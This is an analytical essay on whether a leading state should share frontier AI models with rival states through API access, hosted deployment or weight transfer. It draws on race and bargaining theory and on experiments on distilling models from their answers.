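# Sharing frontier AI with rival states: API access, hosted deployment or weight transfer

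## Three ways to share a frontier model, and what each hands over

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. American companies build the leading ones, and Chinese companies follow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023. A state that is ahead in AI (the leader) can let another state (the recipient) use its models in three ways. Under API (application programming interface) access, the recipient sends requests over a network to a model that runs on the leader's computers. Under a hosted deployment, the model runs in a data centre on the recipient's soil, but the leader or its company keeps some control of it. Under a weight transfer, the recipient gets its own usable copy of the model.

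The recipient may be an ally, a non-aligned state or a rival, and rivals are the hard case. No state has publicly offered a rival the weights of a frontier model, so the evidence on such an offer is indirect. It comes from formal theory, laboratory experiments, dealings with allies and customers, and the record of older technologies such as nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft.

### What it takes to run a model

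Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers are good. The finished weights are stored in a file. To run the model, an operator needs specialised chips and serving software that loads the weights into the chips' memory, breaks each incoming text into small pieces (tokens), runs them through the weights and returns an answer one token at a time. The operator also needs electricity, cooling and skilled staff. Developers correct faults, change safeguards and after some months release a better model, so a user who wants to stay near the frontier needs continuing updates as well as the file.

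*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that the American company Meta lets anyone download. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of memory and needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $25,000 each. At two bytes per weight, it needs eleven, or twelve if users enter the longest texts it accepts. Newer models are larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips to run it, according to Yotta Labs (2026). At the H100's price, 64 chips would cost about $1.6 million, which is a small sum for a government, though the cost grows with the number of people using the model at once.

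The 1.56-terabyte weights file is easy to copy and fits on an ordinary hard disk, but the chips needed to run the model are hard to reproduce. A recipient without chips gains little from the weights, so a leader that also controls the chip supply keeps some influence even after giving the weights away.

### One request, three routes

Suppose an analyst in the recipient state's trade ministry wants to use the model to find weak points in a draft fisheries treaty that the ministry would rather keep from the state sharing the model.

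With API access, the draft leaves the country and travels encrypted to the leader's company, whose computers decrypt it, check the ministry's account, run the model and send back an answer. The company can read and store the question and answer unless a contract forbids it, and even then the ministry has to trust the company to comply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that a developer hosting its own model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. The large providers already have many of these controls. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls on models in use, records usage tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, lists of permitted network addresses at OpenAI, and permissions at Google that administrators grant and revoke for each model. The leader's government can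 also order the company to stop providing access, as American export-control directives showed in June 2026.

A hosted deployment physically keeps the draft in the recipient's country. If the company's staff or remote software run the service, the company may still see the text; if the recipient's own staff run it, perhaps only usage counts go abroad. But the weights are now inside a building that the recipient's police can enter. To protect them, the company can ship them encrypted and allow them to be decrypted only inside an enclave, a sealed area of the chip, with a key that the company holds. The company can then end the service by withholding the key, and the recipient can end it by cutting the power. However, *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), a technical paper on locking models against unauthorised use, warns that a fully working copy can get out of the enclave once a company deploys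 a valuable model on infrastructure that a customer manages.

After a weight transfer, the ministry's own technicians load the model, and nobody abroad learns that the analyst has queried it. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes the corporate equivalent, in which weights, inputs and outputs stay inside the user's network. The recipient can train the model further on its own archives, remove its safeguards, give it to the army or pass it to a third state. *MAIAM* points out that the recipient can do all of this without the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. The leader can still refuse to supply the next version.

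Hosted deployment and weight transfer may use the same data centre. They differ in who controls the keys and the software, so a "sovereign" deployment on national soil can be either one.

| | API access | Hosted deployment | Weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On the leader's computers | In a data centre on the recipient's soil | Wherever the recipient has enough chips |
| Who sees questions and answers | The recipient and the leader's company | The recipient; the company too, if it operates the service | The recipient |
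| Who can change the model | The leader's company | The company; the recipient within limits the company sets | The recipient |
| Who can switch it off | The leader, at once | The leader by withholding keys; the recipient by cutting power | The recipient |
| Who could copy the weights | The leader's company, or a thief who breaks into its systems | The company; the recipient if the protection fails | The recipient and anyone it passes them to |
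| Who supplies new versions | The leader's company | The leader's company | The leader, if it chooses to transfer again |

### Four yardsticks

*Autonomy* is how far the recipient can use, adapt and keep running the model without the leader's consent. A recipient may care about some parts of autonomy more than others. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the benefits of running a model on one's own hardware include privacy, unrestricted further training, stable access to one unchanging version and freedom from outside dependencies. Of these, a hosted deployment may provide only privacy.

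*Leakage* is the capability that the recipient gains for its own models beyond the use the leader granted. The crudest route is copying the weights. Another is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anyone allowed to ask a model enough questions can collect its answers as training data, so recipients can use distillation under all three arrangements. A rival's engineers could also have the model write code for their own training runs, and securing the weights would not prevent this.

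*Revocability* is the leader's ability to end the recipient's use of the model. API access scores highest and weight transfer scores close to zero. Even after a cut-off, the recipient keeps whatever has already leaked.

The lead is the number of months by which the leader's best model is ahead of the rival's best. The *safety margin* is the part of that lead the leader can use for testing, caution or delay without letting the rival overtake it. It is smaller than the lead because the leader cannot observe the rival's progress exactly and needs time to respond to a surprise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause agreed between the United States and China, which lasts only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

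In symbols, let L be the lead in months and r the months the leader must hold in reserve for detection and response. The margin is L − r. Now let an offer leak capability worth k months of the rival's own work, and let the rival in return slow its development by s months:

margin after the offer = L − r − k + s

With a lead of seven months and a reserve of three, the leader starts with a margin of four months. An offer that leaks two months of progress and secures no restraint cuts the margin to two. If the same offer also secures a five-month delay, the margin rises to seven. Apart from the seven-month lead, these figures are invented, and nobody has measured the leak or the delay for a real offer. The rival can end the delay by breaking its word, but it keeps what has leaked for good.

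### Why share with a rival at all

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), the fullest survey of the options, sorts what a leading state could share into resources for building AI (chips, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds such as a share of company profits. Money is the most flexible option for the recipient, and sharing it doesn't involve handing over a model. Resources are the most useful to a country that wants its own AI industry, but each is worth little without the others, as training data are without chips. API access, weight transfer and hosted deployment all give access to finished systems, and hosted deployment also shares resources when the leading state supplies the chips.

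Most of the survey concerns low- and middle-income countries, where the motives for sharing are growth and technological self-determination. The geopolitical motives it describes also apply to rivals. A state that expects a share of the benefits loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to race. A leader can also make access conditional on safety standards. Sharing some tools protects the giver too; the United States already passes satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. Dennis and colleagues also consider a scenario in which the United States is so far ahead that it shares AI with competitor states, in a restricted and conditional form, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. They expect any such programme to face greater political and security difficulties than one for friendly states.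 They also warn, citing formal models of AI races, that sharing technology that narrows the gap may lead a laggard to enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

Several papers propose trades based on these motives. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) proposes that the United States share narrow, mainly defensive models with competitor states if they credibly commit to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American model weights. The time gained would go into safety research, evaluations and slower decisions about deployment. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) outlines a club whose members would regulate frontier AI at home and keep dangerous systems from outsiders in return for benefits including subsidised access to models and dedicated computing capacity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that only states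 certified by an international agency as safely regulated could import advanced chips.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the bargain to adversaries more bluntly in an October 2024 essay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a coalition of democracies grows until its worst adversaries are better off if they "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast, instead proposes an enforced tie between the United States and China. As Scott Alexander summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), China agrees to joint regulation partly because it is losing the race, and the two countries then raise a common ceiling on capabilities at the same pace and make the resulting models available to everyone. Other countries accept the rules in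 exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

These trades depend on how much the leader must hand over to get real restraint from a rival. Justen separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. He counts frontier weights and unmonitored access to the best models as power-sharing. A rival that halts its own programme in return for API access makes a major concession for something the leader can cancel at any time, and Justen observes that revocable benefits need more credibility for that reason. Dennis and colleagues see the same danger for poorer recipients, whom a broken promise could leave more exposed than if they had never planned on the benefit. If the leader hands over the weights, it takes on the risk of betrayal instead. O'Keefe warns that a recipient could defect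 from the agreement and keep the chips and the model.

None of these proposals shows that a rival would accept it. A promise not to steal weights is hard to check, since successful theft may leave no trace. Justen acknowledges that a state expecting payment for slowing down has a reason to speed up first. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues from the recipients' perspective that what the giver calls sharing may amount to dependency and further concentrate power in Washington and Beijing.

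### How new, and how delivered

A leader can choose how new a model to share separately from how to deliver it, though arguments about sharing often consider only two offers: API access to the newest model or transfer of its weights. A leader could host last year's model in a rival state, or hand over the weights of a three-year-old model while selling metered access to the current one. Justen suggests sharing models one to three generations behind the leader's best, and lists other settings a leader can adjust independently: how general the model's purpose is, how strict its filters are, how closely the leader monitors its use, and whether it runs at full or throttled speed.

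An older model puts less at risk if its weights escape, but it is also worth less to states that can already get comparable models. If China's best models trail American ones by seven months on average, an American model much older than that offers China little that it cannot build. States with weaker industries can download Chinese models. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that Chinese developers compete for reach by giving away models good enough for many purposes, and that this reduces the leverage the United States would otherwise have. But MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, which would make an older American model worth more to third countries.

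### Who gets access today

Nearly all real arrangements are with allies or paying customers. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI builds data centres with partner governments and adapts its products to local conditions, with both sides paying, according to The Decoder. Rivals are formally shut out. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their services. China, for its part, has approved no American model for use, according to MacCarthy. He adds that Chinese researchers and company experts still use American models through proxies abroad, and that Chinese authorities have tolerated this but now show signs of cracking down. Rivals therefore have some API access, but without an agreement or any promise in return.

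The closest thing to a weight transfer between rivals is American firms' use of Chinese models whose weights anyone may download. MacCarthy names Airbnb, which reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models. This shows that a state's companies will build on a rival's model when they hold the weights themselves. But these weights come from the follower and go to everyone without conditions, so the example doesn't show what a leader could obtain in exchange for its best model.

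## What models of races and bargaining say about giving away a lead

Sharing a frontier model reduces the leader's lead, so the leader needs to know what advantages that lead provides. In race models, economists and political scientists use game theory to work out how cautious competitors are when one is ahead of the other. Bargaining theory can be used to assess whether a deal will still suit both sides once it has changed how strong they are.

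### How a lead pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team therefore does not mind who succeeds if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

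Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best is ahead of the second best by Δ. To win, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, and it would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it holds back, it can expect s(1 − e), which is the leader's chance of success times what that success is worth to the second team. The leader can raise its own safety until these two are equal:

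s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ / e

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.5. If it gives away half its lead and enmity stays the same, its safety falls to 0.25. If sharing also halves enmity, safety stays at 0.5. Sharing therefore makes this race safer only when it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. However, a leader whose lead is larger than the enmity level already takes every precaution, so it can give away the excess without reducing its safety.

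Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology as a way to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. In their formula, with two teams and a maximum capability of 1, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. But their model takes enmity as a fixed input, so it can't be used to estimate how much a given offer would reduce it.

They also find that disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. That hardly describes companies that test their models constantly, so the finding is weak grounds for objecting to API access, which lets a rival measure the leader's newest model.

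### Dangerous laggards

In that race, the danger comes from a leader who cannot take precautions without risking its lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), looks instead at the risks that the state behind may take. In its model, two states gain knowledge of a technology at random intervals. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the other state too.

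In one model of a race between two states, whether a lead or a tie is safer depends on the enmity between them and on how well the laggard's cruder technology performs. If both are high, the laggard gambles on deploying early. The world then becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance at less risk. If either is only moderate, the laggard waits, and a tie is more dangerous than a lead. If both are low enough, neither state deploys anything until it has mastered the technology. These results hold for particular ranges of disaster risk and technical progress.

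The danger of an offer depends on where the leak leaves the rival. It can rise sharply if the leak brings a rival that had no hope of winning into contention, but it may fall if a desperate and capable rival draws level with the leader. Stafford and colleagues warn against turning this into a general rule about narrowing or widening gaps. They consider reducing enmity a more dependable aim, because more enmity never reduces the risk in their model.

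Sharing safety knowledge can increase the total risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that a state could share techniques that stop an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval, if doing so lowers global risk and reveals nothing sensitive. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back from deploying the most powerful version of AI if its chance of causing disaster is above about 20%. If safety improvements reduce that chance to below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage of the race, and the total risk rises. Further safety improvements then lower the total risk again.

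Experimental evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. Players moved one step if they chose "Safe" and one and a half if they chose "Unsafe", which also paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that players facing a higher maximum risk would play more safely, and that attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the statistical support was weak and depended on which other variables the researchers included. The opponent's previous move was a better predictor, since players tended to respond to an Unsafe choice by choosing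 Unsafe themselves. Setbacks hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how two governments would act if they risked a shared catastrophe.

### Paying a rival with technology

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a working draft, contains the formal model closest to the trade discussed here. Two states can fund research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes a failure that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery brings transformative AI and ends the race. In the cooperative arrangement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state cheats, both go back to racing. This amounts to a standing lagged-generation offer, in which the leader shares technology older than its best.

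Whether the deal works depends on the gap between the two states, which in some cases must be neither too small nor too large. In the paper's numerical example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a fair chance of winning. At a gap of two, both states accept the deal. At three or more, the leader feels too little threatened to make concessions. High stakes make a deal more likely, because the leader is then willing to make concessions to avoid a race. But if each ordinary advance is valuable enough on its own, both states race whatever the gap. This is worrying for AI, because ordinary advances already bring commercial and military benefits.

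Stafford and Trager also explain why offering a rival money to stop racing may fail. While the laggard collects payments, the leader moves further ahead, until the laggard's threat to resume racing is no longer credible and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing before that point. The leader expects this, so it has no reason to start paying. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race again. For some parameter values, the deal holds even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, because such research costs money and a failure would expose it. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the two can instead agree on a fixed timetable of transfers.

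Their draft mentions API access only in a footnote, as a way to compensate the laggard without sharing how the technology works. By their logic, API access resembles money, because the recipient gets a service while its own ability to build models does not improve, and its threat to resume racing fades. Leakage slows the loss of that threat, so some of the leakage that worries the leader also makes the leader's promise more believable. Weights fall between API access and sharing how the technology works, because they give the recipient a working model to study and adapt but not the methods for training the next one.

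Two models from 2026 add further reasons to share. In one, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms develop AI while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. In the cautious outcome, the firm behind always races. The leader runs ahead to a distance of its choosing, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, and not too far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, both pause. Sharing could make both pause sooner. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But the firms show this restraint only when the risk of disaster is high, and otherwise both race. A rival that thinks the danger is exaggerated would therefore accept the shared technology and keep racing.

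*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines complete sharing among companies. In its model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger created by its own research. They would slow to the pace they would choose together, taking 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and are not estimates. The result also requires every lab to publish everything immediately, and Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete. If a state offers a rival one model but continues secret research, the two are still competing to get ahead.

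*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the same economist, gives illustrative figures for how much a rival's restraint reduces risk when two countries compete. If both race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months, it falls to 29%, and if both pause for 12 months, to 27%. The rival's cooperation adds little over that first year. Mainly, it makes a longer pause possible, since a leader that stopped alone for more than a year would lose its lead. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%. This assumes that the danger ends for everyone once the first country gets through the dangerous period safely. If each country has to get through it by itself, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

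### Why promises may not survive the transfer

All these bargains require someone to keep a promise later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both states would prefer to a costly fight. They can still fail to reach it because neither can bind itself to keep its word. In Powell's (2006) *War as a Commitment Problem*, a weak state promises a stronger one a share of future benefits to avoid a fight. If the weak state then grows strong quickly enough, it will want to break the promise. The other state can foresee this, so it uses its strength while it still has it.

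*War as a Commitment Problem* treats bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power as a kind of commitment problem. A frontier model is one of those things. According to Wikisum's notes on Fearon's article, states that bargain over resources cannot credibly promise to use their gains only for peaceful purposes.

Suppose a rival agrees to halt its own training programme in return for the leader's weights. Let F be what it expects to gain from future shipments if it keeps its word, and B what it expects to gain by breaking the agreement and resuming its programme. The promise holds while

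F > B

Before the transfer, the leader can withhold everything. Afterwards, the rival has a better model to build on, which raises B, and F covers only later versions, updates and perhaps chips. The more capable the first shipment, the more tempted the rival is to break the agreement. The leader can limit this temptation by sending small instalments and keeping the most valuable ones for later.

API access creates the opposite problem. A recipient that closes its own laboratories and runs its ministries on the leader's service loses engineers and experience every year. B falls, and the leader can raise its price, demand political concessions or read more of the traffic. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this weaponized interdependence, and in their 2019 article of that name they argue that a state that controls the hub of a network can watch what passes through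 it and cut others off. API access gives the leader both powers. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites research by Copeland which found that trade supports peace only when states do not fear being cut off. A rival that fears losing access will keep its own AI programme going as insurance, even though the offer was meant to stop that programme.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles that apply equally to a promise of continued access. A penalty that looks heavy today, such as a damaged reputation, may look trivial to a country that AI has made far more powerful. A sincere government can also change its mind or lose office. Public pledges therefore have limited value, so they also consider "foreclosure guarantees",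 steps that make breaking the promise very difficult or impossible. A weight transfer guarantees continued use of a model in this way, because the leader cannot take the file back. They add that reassurance is easier when adversaries are unsure whether the United States could gain overwhelming power or would want to abuse it.

A hosted deployment exposes both sides, because either can end it.

An agreement can also weaken while both sides comply. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a secret restart would need to succeed. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. With the paper's assumed payoffs and inspection costs, the two countries can sustain the agreement for just under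 19 months. Halving the inspection costs extends that to almost 32.

### A worked example

None of these race models distinguishes between API access, hosting and weight transfer. They represent capability as a single number and each state as one decision-maker, and most of their inputs are illustrative. They can identify conditions that a deal would need, but not whether two actual governments meet them or how much a particular offer would leak.

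An example with invented numbers shows how to compare the offers. The leader is nine months ahead and keeps three in reserve, so its safety margin is six months. API access to its newest model lets the rival gain two months through leaks, which cuts the lead to seven. Hosting the same model leaks the same two months and adds a 20% chance that the rival steals the weights and closes the remaining gap. The average lead after hosting is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6 months.

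| Offer | Lead afterwards, in months | Safety margin, in months |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | 9 | 6 |
| API access to the newest model | 7 | 4 |
| Newest model, hosted | 5.6 on average (7 or 0) | 2.6 on average (4 or −3) |
| Newest weights | 0 against that generation | −3 |
| Weights eight months behind the newest | 8 | 5 |

The last offer reduces the leader's lead the least. The rival's own best model is nine months behind, so weights that are eight months behind move the rival forward by only one month. In general, weights that are m months behind the newest leave a lead of m months, as long as m is less than the original lead. API access leaves the original lead minus the leak. In this example that is a lead of seven months, so sharing weights that are more than seven months behind preserves more of the lead than API access does. Sharing weights that are nine or more months behind does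 not reduce the lead at all.

However, a rival is unlikely to halt a national programme in exchange for a model barely better than its own. Sellers of downgraded weapons face the same problem. API access would let the rival use a model nine months ahead of anything it has, but the leader would need more than two months of restraint in return to come out ahead. The average for hosting can mislead, because the leader's actual margin would be either four months or minus three months. A cautious government would pay most attention to the negative outcome.

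The comparison changes if leakage recurs. Suppose the leader releases a new generation every six months and the rival otherwise keeps pace. If API access leaks two months each time, a nine-month lead shrinks to one month after four generations. If the rival instead closes two-ninths of the remaining gap each time, the lead shrinks to about 3.3 months. With hosting, the chance of at least one theft over four generations is 59%. A leader that keeps releasing weights eight months behind its newest model stays eight months ahead, because after the first release the rival already has a model of that standard. Whether API leakage is one-off, fading or constant therefore matters more than its size in the first round. Only experiments and reports of actual copying can settle which pattern holds.

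The lead in months is also different from the time for which a leader could stop work. *Agreements Have a Clock* divides the follower's progress into its own research, at speed a, and diffusion from the leader, which closes a share δ of the gap G each month. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so a leader that halts stays ahead for

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

In the paper's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. If an offer doubled δ and left everything else unchanged, the same formula would give about eight months. Chips matter even more, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Data centres that a recipient could seize may therefore reduce the lead more than the model running in them.

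An unreleased model gives the leader more protection. If the leader has one that is four months ahead of anything it offers to others, its true lead is 13 months and every figure in the table rises by four. The order of the offers stays the same, but handing over the newest released weights now leaves a margin of one month instead of minus three, and a theft from a hosted data centre is no longer a disaster. However, holding back a model reduces trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm can hide new capabilities before deploying them, the harder it is for the two firms to sustain restraint, because each can build a larger lead before the other can respond. A rival that suspects the leader of holding back its best model has more reason to keep its own programme running.

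## Experiments on copying a model through its answers

How much of its lead a country gives up by offering API access depends on how much a rival can learn from the model's answers, and on whether the rival can do so again with each new release. The main technique is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. Researchers can study distillation in controlled experiments, though they have mostly used small students and mathematics problems.

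### Four uses of a stronger model

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. In post-training, it first learns to imitate good worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). It then attempts hard problems many times and becomes more likely to use the approaches that succeed (reinforcement learning). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use another company's model in training.

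A laboratory that wants its own model, the student, to translate large programs from one programming language into another can use a teacher model in several ways. It can ask the teacher to write example programs and translations, and add this synthetic data to either phase of training. It can collect the teacher's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that precedes an answer, and train the student to imitate them. It can have the teacher clean its existing data by finding duplicates and subtle errors. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Checking a sum takes little ability, but CNAS points out that only a very capable model can judge whether a translated program keeps every feature of the original.

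Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that grading matters much. He argues in *How distillation is used today* that grading is messy, brings little improvement and would cost too much with the strongest models. He thinks distillation helps most in fine-tuning, where the teacher's reasoning gives the student a starting point.

An API also limits what the student can learn from each answer. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A student with access to all these probabilities learns by minimising

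Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A student that has only the text minimises −log q(y), where y is the one token the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher gives "because" 60%, "although" 30% and "unless" 10%. The probabilities reveal all three options at once. The text reveals one, and the developer would have to repeat the question many times to estimate the others.

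According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training on the teacher's stored probabilities makes the best use of data when access to the teacher is unrestricted, but most frontier models do not provide them. A company distilling its own model has these probabilities, and so would a recipient of the weights.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early results suggested that distillation was a weak way to copy a model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters found the imitations competitive with the original, but on tests of knowledge and coding they barely improved unless the training data covered the task closely. The training gave them ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without much of its ability. Starting from a better base model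 helped more than adding imitation data.

Reasoning traces changed this. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek first showed that a large model could learn to reason without a teacher. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then built an improved version, R1, and used it to produce about 800,000 training samples. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that about 600,000 of these were reasoning problems and the rest covered writing and other general tasks. DeepSeek trained existing models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on the samples. For comparison, it also ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion weights. The model of that size trained on R1's samples scored 72.6% on AIME, against 47% for the one trained by reinforcement learning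 alone.

Much less data can also produce a large gain. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, had a Google Gemini model answer them with visible reasoning, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The model solved 8 of them (26.7%) before fine-tuning and 15 (50%) after, or 17 (56.7%) when the researchers forced it to keep reasoning for longer. The Gemini model solved 18 (60%).

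| Model | Examples from the teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the s1 student before training | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| The same model after s1 training | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | About 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B distilled from R1 | About 800,000 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
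| Qwen 1.5B distilled from R1 | About 800,000 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | Not applicable | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the selected 1,000, while training on a random 1,000 gave much worse results. Only 53.6% of the selected solutions were correct. A thousand solutions with that many errors can't teach much new mathematics, so training on them probably helped the student make better use of what it had learned in pre-training. If so, a rival with a strong base model needs few answers to bring out the model's existing abilities, but many more to add new ones.

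### How much work the answers save

For a rival with fewer chips than the leader, the compute that distillation saves matters most. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that students distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same scores on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. This wide gap between tests suggests that narrow benchmarks exaggerate the benefit. The evidence on broader sets of tasks is patchy. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut compute needs several-fold, but doubts that it can make up for having ten times less compute. If distillation cut compute needs threefold, for example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's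 compute would still be at a 3.3-fold disadvantage.

A serious developer would also keep training the student after distilling it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained models from several families on the same mathematics questions, using distillation, reinforcement learning, or distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The combination did best. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, the opposite of DeepSeek's result. The difference may come from the teachers, since this study used a 14-billion-weight model and DeepSeek used its best one.

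They also measured how often a student got at least one right answer in many attempts. Distillation raised this rate more than reinforcement learning did. It let the student occasionally solve problems it could not solve before, and further training could then make those successes reliable. The traces therefore do not have to be very good, as long as they help the student start solving harder problems.

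Two developers describe current practice similarly. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says that laboratories mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which brings the major gains in ability. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He thinks it still helps a laboratory entering a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. On this account, API leakage would return whenever the leader's model gained a new kind of skill and fade as the rival built its own training in that field.

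### What answers do not carry

A small student model cannot learn everything its teacher can do. In the table, the smaller R1 students score much lower than the larger ones, although all of them trained on the same data. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports a similar limit. A student with 1.7 billion weights stayed below its teacher regardless of the data mix or longer training, while one with 4 billion overtook it. A rival therefore needs its own large base model and the chips to train it.

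A model's breadth of knowledge is also hard to copy, because its answers reveal only the knowledge needed for the questions asked. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it assumes OpenAI distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts. It also warns that distilled models may perform better on the tests they were trained for than in general use.

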